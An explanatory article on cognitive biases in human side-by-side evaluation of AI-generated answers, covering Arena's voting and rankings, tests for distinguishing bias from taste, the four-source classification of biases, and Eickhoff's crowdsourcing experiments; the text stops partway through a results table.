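# Cognitive biases in human evaluation of AI-generated text, classified by source

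## How people compare AI-generated texts, and what counts as a bias

In human evaluation of AI-generated text, people judge the output of a language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers written prompts). Developers rely on it because automatic methods cannot reliably measure much of what makes an answer good, such as a clear explanation or a suitable tone. The judges, called raters, may be paid workers, experts or volunteers. In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Companies use the results to rank models and to train new ones.

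Cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of judgment from a stated standard, can skew these votes. An answer may gain votes because it appears on the left of the screen or reads smoothly. Search engine researchers had already classified such biases by cause: too much information, lack of understanding, the need to judge quickly, and memory. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied that scheme to language models. Classifying biases first requires deciding which preferences count as biases, which is harder than the long published lists suggest, partly because of how the comparisons work.

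### One comparison, from prompt to vote

Arena is a public website for comparing models. It grew out of a student project at UC Berkeley and opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, and then Arena. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported that the site had received more than 82 million votes by mid-2026.

In Arena's Battle Mode, a visitor types a question, and Arena draws two models and shows their answers without names. After reading or skimming the answers, the visitor votes for one, and Arena reveals the names. A visitor who can't decide can ask follow-up questions, which the same two models answer until the visitor votes. Arena then draws a new pair. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes this process as of November 2026. The site's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), also describes "tie" and "both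 are bad" buttons for undecided visitors. Both outcomes appear in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a set of about 128,000 released comparisons.

Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote. Arena's *FAQ* adds that votes cast after the names are revealed do not count towards the official rankings, and the founding paper describes a keyword filter that discards conversations in which a model or company name appears. The visitor still sees everything else about the answers, including their position, length, appearance and friendliness. Because she wrote the prompt, she knows better than anyone what she wanted. But people often ask questions because they do not know the answer, so she may have trouble noticing a false one.

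*Chatbot Arena* explains that it is difficult to set a consistent grading rubric for so many users, so the site deliberately leaves "better" undefined and asks them only to choose between two answers. This makes voting easy, but it also means there is no written standard that a vote could depart from.

Other formats record more than which of two answers a rater prefers. On a rating scale, the rater scores each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, or marks how far she agrees with a statement such as "this answer is complete" (a Likert scale). Scores can show that both answers are very bad, which a simple choice between them cannot. But raters may give the same answer different scores because they use the scale differently, and Elangovan and colleagues cite studies in which choices between two options were more consistent than ratings. Some formats fall in between. NVIDIA, for example, has annotators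 pick one of five steps from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", reject both outputs, or skip. A rater can also put several answers in order. Ordering four answers settles six pairs at once, but the rater has to keep four texts in mind. All of these formats are open to bias because they record how an answer strikes the rater.

### What happens to the votes

The votes feed a public leaderboard. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on it, according to the policy Arena published in April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Under the same policy, developers can enter unreleased models under code names, and Arena gives them the results and conversation data to help improve those models. Under its earlier name, LMArena, the company wrote that its users' preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and which ones get released.

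Since July 2026, Arena has also used millions of past votes to train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. When a new model comes out, the reward model's outputs are used in place of human votes, so a provisional score is ready within an hour. Arena reports that the resulting rankings correlate above 0.98 with those from live votes. But the reward model is trained to match human votes whether the reasons behind them are good or bad, so it can also reproduce their biases. If people favour padding, a reward model that closely matches their votes will give padded answers higher scores.

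To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every competitor one number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the strengths. When a equals b, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. As a rises above b, the exponential shrinks towards zero and the probability rises towards 1. The odds that A beats B are exp(a − b), so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B two times to one, and B beats C two times to one, A should beat C four times to one. This lets a leaderboard rank two models that have rarely been compared directly. A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. The basic formula doesn't allow for ties, so analysts often count a tie as half a win for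 each side.

Arena reports the strengths on the scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first for software questions with 1,549 points, and GPT-6 Astra ranked fifteenth with 1,527 (Arena, 2026). Multiplying the 22-point gap by ln(10)/400 gives a − b ≈ 0.127, for which the formula gives 0.532. So the first-place model should win about 53 in 100 comparisons with the fifteenth-place model, leaving aside the corrections for length and formatting that Arena can build into its scores.

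In 1,000 votes, that margin is 532 to 468, and it would disappear if 32 people changed their minds. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. When rankings are this close, even a weak bias is a concern.

### Bias, noise and taste

A heuristic is a mental shortcut, a rule that saves effort and is often, but not always, right, such as "pick the answer with more detail". *Cognitive Biases in Search* (Azzopardi, 2021), a review of how cognitive biases affect people who use search engines, defines a cognitive bias as "a systematic pattern of deviations in thinking which may lead to errors". Researchers usually measure the deviation against a model of rational choice, such as probability theory. Elangovan and colleagues define biases more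 bluntly, as systematic errors in judgment, or aspects of judgment that drive irrational behaviour, and say that they usually come from relying on heuristics. The difference between "may lead to errors" and "errors" is central to a long dispute in psychology.

Both definitions require the deviation to be systematic, which distinguishes bias from random error, or noise. A rater who misclicks, loses concentration or wavers between two equally good answers adds noise. These errors go in both directions, so they average out over many votes. If two models have a true win rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ±3 percentage points after 1,000 votes between them and about ±0.3 after 100,000. But a bias that adds two points to one model's win rate still adds two points after 100,000 votes, and the smaller margin of error makes the inflated result look more certain. The range of ranks that Arena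 prints beside each score comes from such margins, so it reflects statistical uncertainty but not any bias that the voters share.

Differences of taste are harder to separate from bias, because taste is systematic too. One person may always prefer short answers and another long ones, and neither is making a mistake. Arena lists the fact that "different users value different qualities" among the difficulties of training a program on its votes. If most visitors like long answers, a leaderboard that favours long answers accurately reflects their taste, whether or not that taste is wise.

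A regular preference is a bias only if it also violates a standard, and Arena's voters never received one. Such a standard could come from three sources, and each suggests a test.

One can test for inconsistency by changing a feature that should not matter, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the vote changes. The cleanest example is swapping the two answers between left and right. This swap test is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing which answer is better, and it shows cause and effect directly. However, the experimenter must decide beforehand which features should not matter, and the experiment cannot show whether that decision is right.

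One can compare votes with an answer key. If one reply gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 100 °C and the other gives 90 °C, a vote for the second is wrong whatever the rater's taste. A single wrong vote may come from ignorance or carelessness, so showing a bias requires a pattern of wrong votes that follows some feature of the text. Arena now applies a partial answer key on a large scale. It extracts the checkable claims from a sample of answers, has search programs estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and gives the win to the answer with the higher average. After checking more than two million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' scores from voters and their scores for accuracy. Not all of that disagreement is bias, because voters have good reason to dislike a refusal to answer, even though it contains no false claims.

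The key can be a measure of how well something works in use rather than a set of facts. Elangovan and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people chose between a one-level and a two-level menu for sorting categories. They preferred the two-level menu, although the one-level menu was much faster to use and led to fewer errors. Similarly, the model whose email drafts people like best may not be the one that saves them the most time.

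Finally, a researcher can test whether the rater would stand by her reason after thinking it over. The researcher might tell her, "You chose this one because it was on the left", and ask whether she is content with that reason. This reflection test uses the rater's own standard, so unlike an answer key, it allows for differences in taste. It is also the hardest test to run, because raters may not know what influenced them and can give an acceptable reason for nearly any choice when asked.

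### Four preferences put to the tests

The table applies the tests to four preferences that a rater on a site like Arena might show.

| Preference | Swap test | Answer key | Reflection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left of two identical answers | Bias | Bias, if a tie is on offer | Bias |
| The longer answer | Bias, if the extra words are padding | Bias only where the longer answer is worse on the facts | Depends on what the rater wanted |
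| The answer with citations | Bias, if irrelevant links work as well as real ones | Bias only where the cited claims are false | Usually no bias, until the rater opens the links |
| The warmer answer | Depends on whether tone matters for the task | Mostly silent | Usually no bias |

The first row is the easiest case, but even there a single vote can't reveal a bias, because a rater who sees no difference still has to choose a side. A bias would appear in the total. If 1,000 raters each choose between identical answers, about 500 should pick the left one, and a count of 560 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* for 12 May records that these votes favoured the model on the left, and Arena now corrects for this. Arena also discards the rare comparisons between two answers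 from the same model. These are useless for ranking models but would be close to ideal for measuring the preference for the left side, because neither side has any advantage in quality, although the wording will usually differ.

A preference for longer texts is hard to classify as a bias because nobody can change the length of a text and nothing else. The extra words either add information, which gives raters a reason to prefer them, or repeat what is already there. If adding pure padding changes the votes, the experiment has shown a bias towards padding, which is narrower than a bias towards length. A rater swayed by padding may still choose the better answer according to the answer key, if the padded answer is correct and the short one contains a mistake. On reflection, a student who wanted a thorough explanation may be glad she chose the long answer, while someone who wanted a phone number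 may not.

For citations, the result of the reflection test depends on what the rater knows. Most raters would sincerely say that they prefer an answer that names its sources because they can check them, and this is a sensible reason. But suppose the experimenter replaces the links with links to unrelated pages and the votes stay the same. Then the appearance of sourcing influenced the votes, and the ability to check the sources did not. If the raters saw the unrelated pages, many would presumably withdraw their votes. The test can therefore give different results for the same vote before and after the rater opens the links, and there is no obvious rule for how much she should learn before her second thoughts count.

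The tests for bias disagree most about a warm tone. If a friendlier rewrite of an answer keeps every fact and wins more often, that shows a bias only if friendliness is irrelevant to the task. It may be irrelevant to a question about a tax deadline, but it matters in a reply to someone whose father has just died. Warmth has no answer key, so comparing votes with a key can reveal a bias only when a kind but false answer beats a curt and true one. Many people would also still prefer the warmer text, even after long reflection. Arena partly agrees with them. The company writes that rewarding style "is not an incorrect thing to do", because communicating well is part of the job, but it worries that style may hide errors. That seems the right distinction. Liking a warm answer is a matter of taste, but scoring it as more accurate because it is warm is an instance of the halo effect, in which an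 overall impression determines the score on a separate quality. If evaluators only vote for the "better" answer, their votes don't show which of these happened.

The claim that "raters are biased towards X" is incomplete unless it states the standard for judging bias. A study that swaps features and a study that checks facts can both correctly report a bias, even if they identify different votes as biased.

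### Are shortcuts mistakes?

The question of standards goes back to an older disagreement about heuristics, and Azzopardi sets out both sides. The modern study of cognitive biases began with the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who compared people's judgments with the rules of rational choice and found regular departures. Kahneman later described thinking as a tension between a fast, automatic system and a slow, effortful one, with errors occurring when the fast one dominates. In a popular example, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 110 cents and the pair 120. The right answer is 5 cents, which only 52% of participants gave in one study.

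The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd consider the same habits close to good design. Because people have limited time, information and processing capacity, a "fast and frugal" rule that ignores most of the evidence can usually lead to good decisions, and sometimes speed matters more than accuracy. On this view, the bat-and-ball problem shows little about everyday judgment, because its author designed it to make a generally useful habit fail.

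This disagreement is less about facts than it seems. Both sides accept that people use shortcuts and that shortcuts sometimes fail, but they judge the shortcuts by different standards. Tversky and Kahneman compare judgments with logic and probability theory, while Gigerenzer and Todd ask how well a rule serves the person using it in a particular environment. The evidence from search engines cannot settle the matter because, as Azzopardi points out, most of that research set out to find biases and their harmful effects. He even asks whether the researchers are subject to an observer-expectancy effect, in which a scientist's expectations shape the result.

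Gigerenzer and Todd have a strong case when applied to someone choosing between two answers on Arena, such as an unpaid volunteer with a question about bread. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 out of 100 pairs across the site. If she always picks the longer one, she is right 70% of the time with almost no effort. Checking carefully might get her to 80% but take her ten minutes each time. It would be odd to call her irrational for skipping the check.

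Raters who favor longer texts can distort a leaderboard, even if that rule serves each of them well across all the pairs they see. Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes longer texts. Each should win half the time. If a fifth of the raters always pick the longer text and the rest judge perfectly, the wordier model gets all of the first group's votes and half of the rest, or 60% in total. Before any correction for length, that is a lead of about 70 points, three times the gap between first and fifteenth place on the software list. Adding more raters like these does not help, because their mistakes always favor the same model.

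The rule may also become less accurate. Gigerenzer and Todd's defence depends on the environment in which a rule is used, and length is a useful sign of quality only while longer answers tend to be better. Developers receive the raters' votes, and those who train models on them will learn that longer answers win. They can then make answers longer without adding the substance that once came with length. If enough developers do this, the figure of 70 in 100 will fall, and the raters' own votes will have helped make length a less reliable sign of quality for those who still use it.

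## The four sources of bias, and where each bias belongs

Published lists of cognitive biases run to almost 200 entries, too many for the designer of a comparison to check one by one. Sorting them by source, or cause, lets the designer work out which conditions her task creates and watch for the biases that go with them. The four-source scheme began as a blog post, and the papers that introduced it to language model research did not test it.

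### From a blog post to language model research

In 2016 Buster Benson, a writer and product manager, posted a "Cognitive bias cheat sheet" on Medium. He grouped biases by the problem behind them, such as having too much information, and then by how people cope with that problem. John Manoogian III (jm3) turned the result into *Cognitive Bias Codex*, a poster and data file. It lists 189 entries in four groups and twenty subgroups. Anchoring, for instance, is in the group "Too Much Information", under "We notice when something has changed".

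The codex's total is inflated because it lists the Forer effect and the Barnum effect separately, though they are the same thing, and counts Murphy's law and Occam's razor as biases. It also puts negativity bias in two different groups. In *A Task-based Taxonomy of Cognitive Biases for Information Visualization*, Dimara, Franconeri and colleagues (2018) checked a similar list, the 176 biases named on Wikipedia in November 2017, by looking for an experiment on each. They dropped 21 because they found no suitable source, but their search was quick, so evidence for some of those may exist.

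Azzopardi brought the scheme into search research in 2021. He took the four groups and the figure of "over 180" biases from Benson, and used the groups to arrange 35 empirical papers. He also sorted the papers by subject (health, politics and the web in general) and by stage: typing a query, examining the list of results, judging a single result, and rating the whole search. He did not search the literature systematically, and the coverage is uneven. Eleven of the papers deal with confirmation bias and nine with order effects, but only one deals with the decoy effect and one with the peak-end rule.

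Elangovan and colleagues restated the four groups in a single sentence in 2024 and credited Azzopardi. For the count of 180 biases, they cited him and a 1974 paper by Tversky and Kahneman that described three heuristics, but not Benson's blog post. Benson has since changed the scheme. A later page on his website, *Cognitive Biases*, sorts more than 200 biases under three problems (information, meaning and time) and no longer gives memory its own group. Researchers kept using the older version. In *Search under Uncertainty*, Liu and Azzopardi (2024) offered it to conference participants as a checklist for looking up studies.

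Elangovan and colleagues spend little of their paper on the four sources. They mainly propose a framework of six "pillars" for human evaluation: consistent results, scoring criteria that suit the task, test questions that separate strong models from weak ones, attention to user experience, responsible AI (safety and privacy, for example), and a cost low enough for wide use. They place biases under user experience, which they found the field neglects. Of the 238 papers they counted with "human" and "eval" in the title, only 16 mentioned usability or a related term in the title or abstract.

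The paper's practical advice on biases is to split a text into single facts and have raters check each one, randomly swap the models between positions A and B, ask the same person to rate an item more than once, and test whether the output helps people in real use. None of this advice depends on the four sources. The paper is a position paper and tests neither the framework nor the classification.

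### What each source covers

A rater has too much information when she has more in front of her than she can attend to, which can easily happen with two 800-word answers. She has to filter, and according to Azzopardi she tends to notice changes, details that agree with her beliefs, and things that are already on her mind, often repeated, or visually striking.

Benson and Azzopardi call lack of understanding "not enough meaning". The rater can read every word but can't tell what the text means, so she fills the gap with stereotypes, familiar things, or the opinions of authorities and other people. Elangovan and colleagues extend this source to include a lack of information. This is a larger change than it looks, because a rater who understands the subject can still lack information, for example when the answer she is rating leaves out a proof.

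The need to judge quickly is a source of bias when time is short. The rater prefers options that look simple and complete, favours whatever is immediately in front of her, and avoids choices she can't undo. Memory is a source of bias when she judges from what she remembers. People keep the gist, lose specifics, and reduce a long sequence to a few key moments.

The table follows Azzopardi's classification except for position bias and the halo effect, which he does not assign to a source. It follows Elangovan and colleagues for position bias and the codex for the halo effect. The examples are invented.

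| Bias | Definition | Source | In a comparison of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Favouring an answer because of its place on the screen or in a list | Too much information | The left answer wins more often, whatever it contains |
| Anchoring | Adjusting too little from the first piece of information received | Too much information | The left answer prices a repair at $900, so the correct $300 on the right looks too low |
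| Framing effect | Changing one's judgment because of how a question or option is worded or presented | Too much information | "90 of 100 patients survive" beats "10 of 100 patients die" |
| Confirmation bias | Favouring what agrees with an existing belief and discounting what does not | Too much information | A rater who believes vitamin C cures colds picks the answer that agrees |
| Availability bias | Judging something likelier because it comes to mind easily | Too much information | After news of a plane crash, an answer that calls flying dangerous seems right |
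| Bandwagon effect | Adopting a judgment because others have made it | Lack of understanding | A counter shows that 80% chose A, and the rater chooses A |
| Exposure effect | Growing to like something through repeated or longer contact | Lack of understanding | A rater prefers the style of the assistant she uses every day |
| Halo effect | Letting an overall impression decide the score on a separate quality | Lack of understanding | A well-written answer gets a high score for accuracy |
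| Ambiguity effect | Avoiding an option because some information about it is missing | Need to judge quickly | An equally good answer loses because it gives no date |
| Decoy effect | Shifting towards one option when a similar but worse one joins the set | Need to judge quickly | Adding a poor copy of B makes B beat A |
| Dunning-Kruger effect | Overestimating one's ability at a task because one lacks the skill to see the gap | Need to judge quickly | A rater who can't program confidently picks code that won't run |
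| Priming effect | Responding differently because of something seen earlier | Memory | After a run of terrible answers, a mediocre one seems good |
| Order effects | Giving extra weight to what came first (primacy) or last (recency) | Memory | In a long chat, the opening exchange decides the vote |
| Peak-end rule | Remembering an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end | Memory | One brilliant reply and a friendly goodbye outweigh ten dull turns |

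The decoy effect needs at least three options, so it cannot occur in an ordinary side-by-side comparison. It could matter when a rater ranks four answers.

### Biases that fit more than one source

Position bias is the hardest bias to classify, because there are good reasons to file it under any of the four sources. Elangovan and colleagues use it as an example of too much information, where someone facing a long list of search results clicks the first link to get through it quickly. Azzopardi discusses it separately from his four groups because researchers disagree about its cause. Some think searchers have learned to trust the search engine's ranking, which could place the bias under lack of meaning, where the codex files deference to authority. Others think searchers satisfice, taking the first acceptable result to save effort, which looks more like haste.

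A third explanation of the clicks is order effects, which Azzopardi classifies under memory. In one set of search logs, the tenth link on a page received more clicks than the ninth, and the eleventh, at the top of the next page, received more than either. If people simply chose the link that was easiest to reach, clicks should have kept decreasing down the list.

Not all of these explanations apply to a pair of AI-written answers. A rater has only two answers to read rather than a long list. If the site assigns sides at random, position is also unrelated to quality, so the rater has no reason to trust the left answer more. A rater who favours the left answer may therefore have a different reason from a searcher who clicks the top link, even though researchers call both position bias.

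The ambiguity effect concerns missing information, yet Azzopardi and the codex both file it under haste, apparently because people in a hurry prefer an option that looks complete to one they would have to investigate. But the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who described the effect in 1961, used bets on urns of coloured balls, and people avoided the urn with the unknown mixture even though nobody was hurrying them. Elangovan and colleagues' wider definition of lack of understanding would include the ambiguity effect. The right category may depend on the task. If an answer omits the dose of a medicine, more time will help a rater who is free to look it up, but not one who has to judge from the text alone.

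Anchoring and primacy can often explain the same observation. Suppose a rater reads a wrong figure on the left and then distrusts the correct one on the right. This could be anchoring, which is classed under too much information, or primacy, which is classed under memory. Azzopardi puts them in separate groups but concedes that they tend to occur together, or that researchers at least conflate them. One way to separate them is to keep both answers visible during the vote, so that the rater hardly needs to rely on memory. If the first answer still has an advantage, memory is probably not the cause. Azzopardi also extends anchoring to long-held beliefs, which makes it hard to distinguish from confirmation bias.

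Biases in sequential judgments are also hard to classify. In two crowdsourcing studies, people who first saw clearly irrelevant search results rated the next ones higher. Azzopardi describes this as priming, a memory effect, but his table lists one of the studies under anchoring.

For language models, the most important misfit concerns processing fluency, or how easily a text is read and understood. Elangovan and colleagues explain that people tend to believe what they can process easily, whether because of clear wording, repetition or familiarity. The codex puts the resulting biases in three separate groups, with the illusory truth effect (repeated claims seem truer) under too much information, the halo effect under not enough meaning, and the rhyme-as-reason effect (rhyming claims seem truer) under the need to act fast. *CogBias* (2026), which classifies the biases of language models themselves,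 has a single family for cases where form or presentation, rather than content, drives judgment. That single family would suit human readers of smooth text better than the codex's three groups.

### The argument for sorting by source

A wrong label does little harm in a reading list. It matters when someone uses the scheme to design an evaluation, because she then relies on an argument that neither Azzopardi nor Elangovan and colleagues spell out:

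- Each bias has a main source.
- A designer can tell from the task which sources are present.
- Removing a source reduces the biases that come from it.

If all three premises hold, she can inspect her task, predict the biases and prevent them, without running an experiment on each one.

Assigning each bias a main source assumes that psychologists know what causes biases, but Dimara and colleagues report that psychologists disagree about the causes. The psychologist Rüdiger Pohl divided biases into those of memory, thinking and judgment, but acknowledged that most biases of thinking and judgment also involve memory. Dimara and colleagues therefore sorted 154 biases by the kind of task in which experimenters had observed them, such as estimating a quantity or making a decision, rather than by cause.

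A defender could make the weaker claim that a bias has a main source within a particular task. This is more plausible, and it fits the ambiguity effect well, but it means that someone has to find the source for each task instead of looking it up in a table.

Azzopardi adds that several biases usually act at once, and that researchers largely don't know whether these add up, cancel out or dominate one another. In one study, searchers kept issuing queries to find support for their beliefs, while the search engine was set up to return results that contradicted them. Repeated exposure to those results tended to sway the searchers anyway. Confirmation bias and the exposure effect worked against each other, so the final change of opinion doesn't measure either one. Similarly, if the winning answer in a vote between two chatbots was longer, friendlier and shown on the left, the vote doesn't show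 how much each of these mattered.

Identifying the sources of bias in a task doesn't always help a designer narrow down which biases to expect. For example, an Arena visitor may face two long answers to a question she can't answer herself. She has little reason to spend more than a minute on them, and she has to remember one while reading the other. All four sources are present, so the scheme predicts every bias.

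It also leaves out financial incentives. Azzopardi describes an assessor who earns a fee per label and can see how earlier assessors voted. Copying the majority is quick, and if the majority is usually right, it also keeps her accuracy high enough to get paid. This looks exactly like the bandwagon effect to an observer, but she may be doing it deliberately. Hiding the earlier votes would stop the copying in either case. Explaining the subject to her, the remedy that "lack of understanding" suggests, would help only if she were copying because she was unsure.

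Researchers may also attribute behaviour to a source of bias because they expect to find it. Azzopardi gives an example from health searches, where experimenters marked "cinnamon helps with diabetes" as wrong and suspected bias, though some participants may have meant that cinnamon can replace sugar. Similarly, people may click on pages that recommend a treatment because up to 80% of the top-ranked pages may favour it, rather than to confirm their beliefs. Controlled studies provide better evidence of confirmation bias, as people in them spent less time on articles that contradicted their beliefs.

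A long list of named biases makes this problem worse, because almost any result fits one of the names. Two health studies found that the first search result influenced people's answers most, and another found the reverse. The former finding counts as primacy and the latter as recency, so each confirms an order effect. To test the scheme, a researcher has to say beforehand which of the two it predicts.

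The evidence that removing a source reduces the bias is mixed. People who put more effort into health searches gave more accurate answers, which fits the idea that haste causes errors, although careful people may differ in other ways. An interface designed to reduce order effects and anchoring partly reduced order effects but did not reduce anchoring. When researchers tried to counter confirmation bias by showing searchers answers that contradicted their beliefs, the searchers ran fewer searches and read less. Azzopardi concludes that biases are easier to exploit than to correct.

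Some sources of bias can't be removed. Researchers can't give volunteers a medical degree before they compare two diagnoses, and shortening the answers would change what the volunteers are judging. Other remedies work without changing the source. Randomly swapping the sides on which answers appear doesn't change raters' preference for the left, but it spreads the advantage evenly across the models. In *A Framework for Studying Biases in Visualization Research*, Calero Valdez, Ziefle and Sedlmair had already criticised Benson's codex because it helps to organise biases but gives little insight into how to measure or counteract them.

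The classification's one modest use is to suggest which experiments to run, though it can't replace them. Each source of bias corresponds to a condition that an experimenter can vary. She can shorten the texts, explain the subject, allow more time or keep everything on screen, and then see whether the votes change.

### Sorting by task design instead

A designer can also classify biases by features of the task rather than by the rater's thinking. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) traces annotators' biases to instructions and task design. For example, hiding a study's purpose can produce an ambiguity effect, and revealing information in stages can produce anchoring. The most developed version of this approach is *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), which adapts twelve questions that Kahneman and two co-authors wrote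 for business decisions. Each question links a bias to a feature of the task. For the bandwagon effect, the designer asks whether workers get any idea of other people's evaluations. For self-interest, she asks whether workers could gain by judging some items differently from others. This last question covers the paid assessor, who is missing from the four sources.

The checklist groups some biases oddly, treating primacy and recency as forms of anchoring and putting the decoy and ambiguity effects under the halo effect. A few items, such as loss aversion, mainly concern who accepts or abandons a job, but they can still affect the results by changing who the raters are.

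Draws and colleagues tried the checklist on a task of their own, in which 109 paid workers labelled the stance of web pages about zoos or social networks on a seven-point scale. Agreement was poor, at 0.21 on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Based on the checklist, the researchers suspected confirmation bias, anchoring and a halo effect. Workers' own opinions correlated with their average label (0.27), which suggested confirmation bias, and their first label correlated with the average of the rest (0.31), which suggested anchoring. There was no sign of a halo effect.

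The anchoring result is weak evidence because a worker would give high labels from first to last, even without an anchor, if they read every page as favourable or if their topic happened to attract favourable pages.

For the final round, the researchers kept only pages with a clear stance, hired workers with better records and covered nine topics. Agreement rose to 0.79, and the two correlations fell to −0.07 and 0.04. This is encouraging for task redesign, but the researchers changed several things at once, and only 56 workers took part. The new data were only two to three times as likely without a correlation as with one.

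The result doesn't fit neatly into the four sources. Draws and colleagues thought ambiguous pages were the main cause of the problem. Removing those pages seems to address "lack of understanding", but Azzopardi classifies both confirmation bias and anchoring under "too much information".

They also applied the checklist to 27 papers from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of HCOMP, a leading conference on crowdsourcing. All the papers described paid online tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. Three of the researchers decided by majority vote which biases could have affected each task. They marked salience bias, the pull of whatever stands out, in 93% of the papers, anchoring in 81%, the halo effect in 78% and the bandwagon effect in 15%. Only 8 of the 27 papers discussed any of the biases the researchers had identified.

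A "yes" meant only that the researchers could not rule the bias out from the task description, so these percentages do not measure how often workers were biased. A question that gets a "yes" for 93% of tasks also does little to separate risky designs from safe ones. The bandwagon question is more useful because a designer can answer it by looking at the screen. If raters can see how others voted, she can hide the tally. The question of whether something might stand out gets a "yes" whenever one text can be longer or bolder than the other, and that answer doesn't show whether the difference changed any votes.

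## A crowdsourcing experiment that induced four biases in one task

*Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) tested experimentally whether features of a task can induce anchoring and the bandwagon, ambiguity and decoy effects. Eickhoff gave paid online workers a simple judging task, altered the screen in a different way for each bias, and compared the workers' answers with those of experts. Researchers usually blamed bad crowdsourced labels on workers who cheat, lack the skill or mean harm. Eickhoff suspected that task design also causes honest, capable workers to make mistakes, in which case stricter screening of workers would not be enough.

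### The task and the neutral screen

Each worker read a document and a short description of a topic, then marked the document as relevant or not relevant to the topic. Search researchers need such labels to measure whether a search engine finds the right pages. Eickhoff took his documents from three collections: web pages, newswire stories from 1987 to 1992, and biomedical articles. All of them came with gold labels, which researchers treat as correct when they measure other raters. Experts working for NIST, the US standards agency, had made these labels for TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems.

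The neutral screen showed only the topic, the title and the full text. Workers received one document at a time so that earlier documents would not affect their judgment. They agreed with the experts about 80% of the time. In the first tests of anchoring, the bandwagon effect and the ambiguity effect, half of the documents were relevant, so guessing would have scored 50%.

### Four changes to the screen

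To induce anchoring, Eickhoff split the judgment into two steps. Workers first saw the topic and the document's age in days, length in words and "k-Index", an unexplained random number between 0 and 5. Age and length correlate only weakly with relevance (−0.16 and 0.23), so the first votes were close to guesses, and 49% were correct. Eickhoff then showed workers the title and text and asked them to update their votes. Their accuracy rose to only 67%, while a control group that saw all the same information at once reached 81%. This result would follow if about 44% of the first votes stayed the same and the rest became as accurate as the control group's.

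Eickhoff attributes this to anchoring on uninformative data, but workers may also have kept their first votes because changing them took effort or because people dislike contradicting themselves. When he reversed the steps, showing the text first and the three facts second, accuracy returned to the control group's level, so voting in two steps doesn't in itself confuse workers. But the reversal can't separate anchoring from inertia, because a worker who never changes her vote does well if she reads the text before casting it. Azzopardi describes the first step as a vote on a summary of a search result, which makes the workers' behavior seem more reasonable than it was, because a summary, unlike a random number, offers a clue to relevance.

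To induce the bandwagon effect, Eickhoff added a count of earlier votes to each choice. At first he invented the counts, claiming that between zero and ten of ten earlier workers had found the document relevant. Workers chose "relevant" more often as the claimed number rose, whatever the experts had decided. Invented majorities against relevance had a somewhat weaker effect, and near-even splits had little. He then showed the true counts, and accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, which he attributes to later workers following early votes that were wrong. As votes accumulated, agreement with the existing majority rose steeply when workers could see the votes, but only gently when they were hidden.

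Copying alone can't easily explain a lower average accuracy. If one worker is right 80% of the time and everyone after her copies her vote, they are all right 80% of the time. Copying does make the majority vote less reliable, because three independent votes at 80% accuracy produce a correct majority about 90% of the time, while three copies of one vote stay at 80%. For the average to fall, something else has to happen. For example, the few workers who would have judged a difficult document correctly could switch to the majority's wrong answer.

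To test whether missing information would put workers off (the ambiguity effect), Eickhoff showed each document's age, length and k-Index beside its title and text, but replaced all three values with "unknown" for half of the documents. Workers marked 59% of the documents as relevant when the values were present, close to the 58% on the neutral screen. When the values were missing, the figure fell to 44%, regardless of true relevance. Yet workers could see for themselves how long the text was, and the k-Index was useless anyway. Half of the documents were actually relevant, so workers were somewhat too generous when they had the values and somewhat too strict when they didn't. The 15-point drop therefore measures a change in willingness to say "relevant", not how many more mistakes workers made.

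In a follow-up, Eickhoff hid each value separately with a set probability. "Relevant" votes declined until that probability reached about 60%, then levelled off and partly recovered, perhaps because workers got used to the gaps. Workers still chose "relevant" less often when every value was missing from every document than when no values were missing. He suggests leaving a field out of every document if some documents lack it.

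In the decoy effect test, workers ranked three documents by relevance. Every set contained a relevant document, A, and a non-relevant one, B. For one group, the third document was a decoy, C, which resembled B but had a lower BM25 score for the topic. BM25 is a standard formula that scores documents by the search words they contain. For the other group, the third document was D, a non-relevant document unlike A or B. Workers ranked B first 35% of the time when the third document was C, and 12% when it was D. In both groups, A was still the most common first choice.

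The 23-point gap may overstate the decoy's effect, because no group ranked A and B without a third document. Some workers may have found D convincing and ranked it first when they would otherwise have chosen B. If the obviously weak C replaced D, those workers would rank B first even if C did not change how they saw B.

### The main experiment

Eickhoff then ran all five screens on a larger scale. He drew 500 topic-document pairs from each of nine yearly TREC tasks and collected three labels per pair on each screen, paying 3 cents a label on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. He reports a total of 135,000 labels, but the numbers he multiplies come to 67,500. Each extra value now had a 50% chance of being "unknown", and the vote counts were true. In the decoy version, only the top-ranked document counted as relevant.

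| Screen | Accuracy against expert labels | Tasks with a significant loss | Correlation with the expert ranking of search systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.79 | – | 0.74 to 0.93 |
| Decoy | 0.71 | 5 of 9 | 0.66 to 0.86 |
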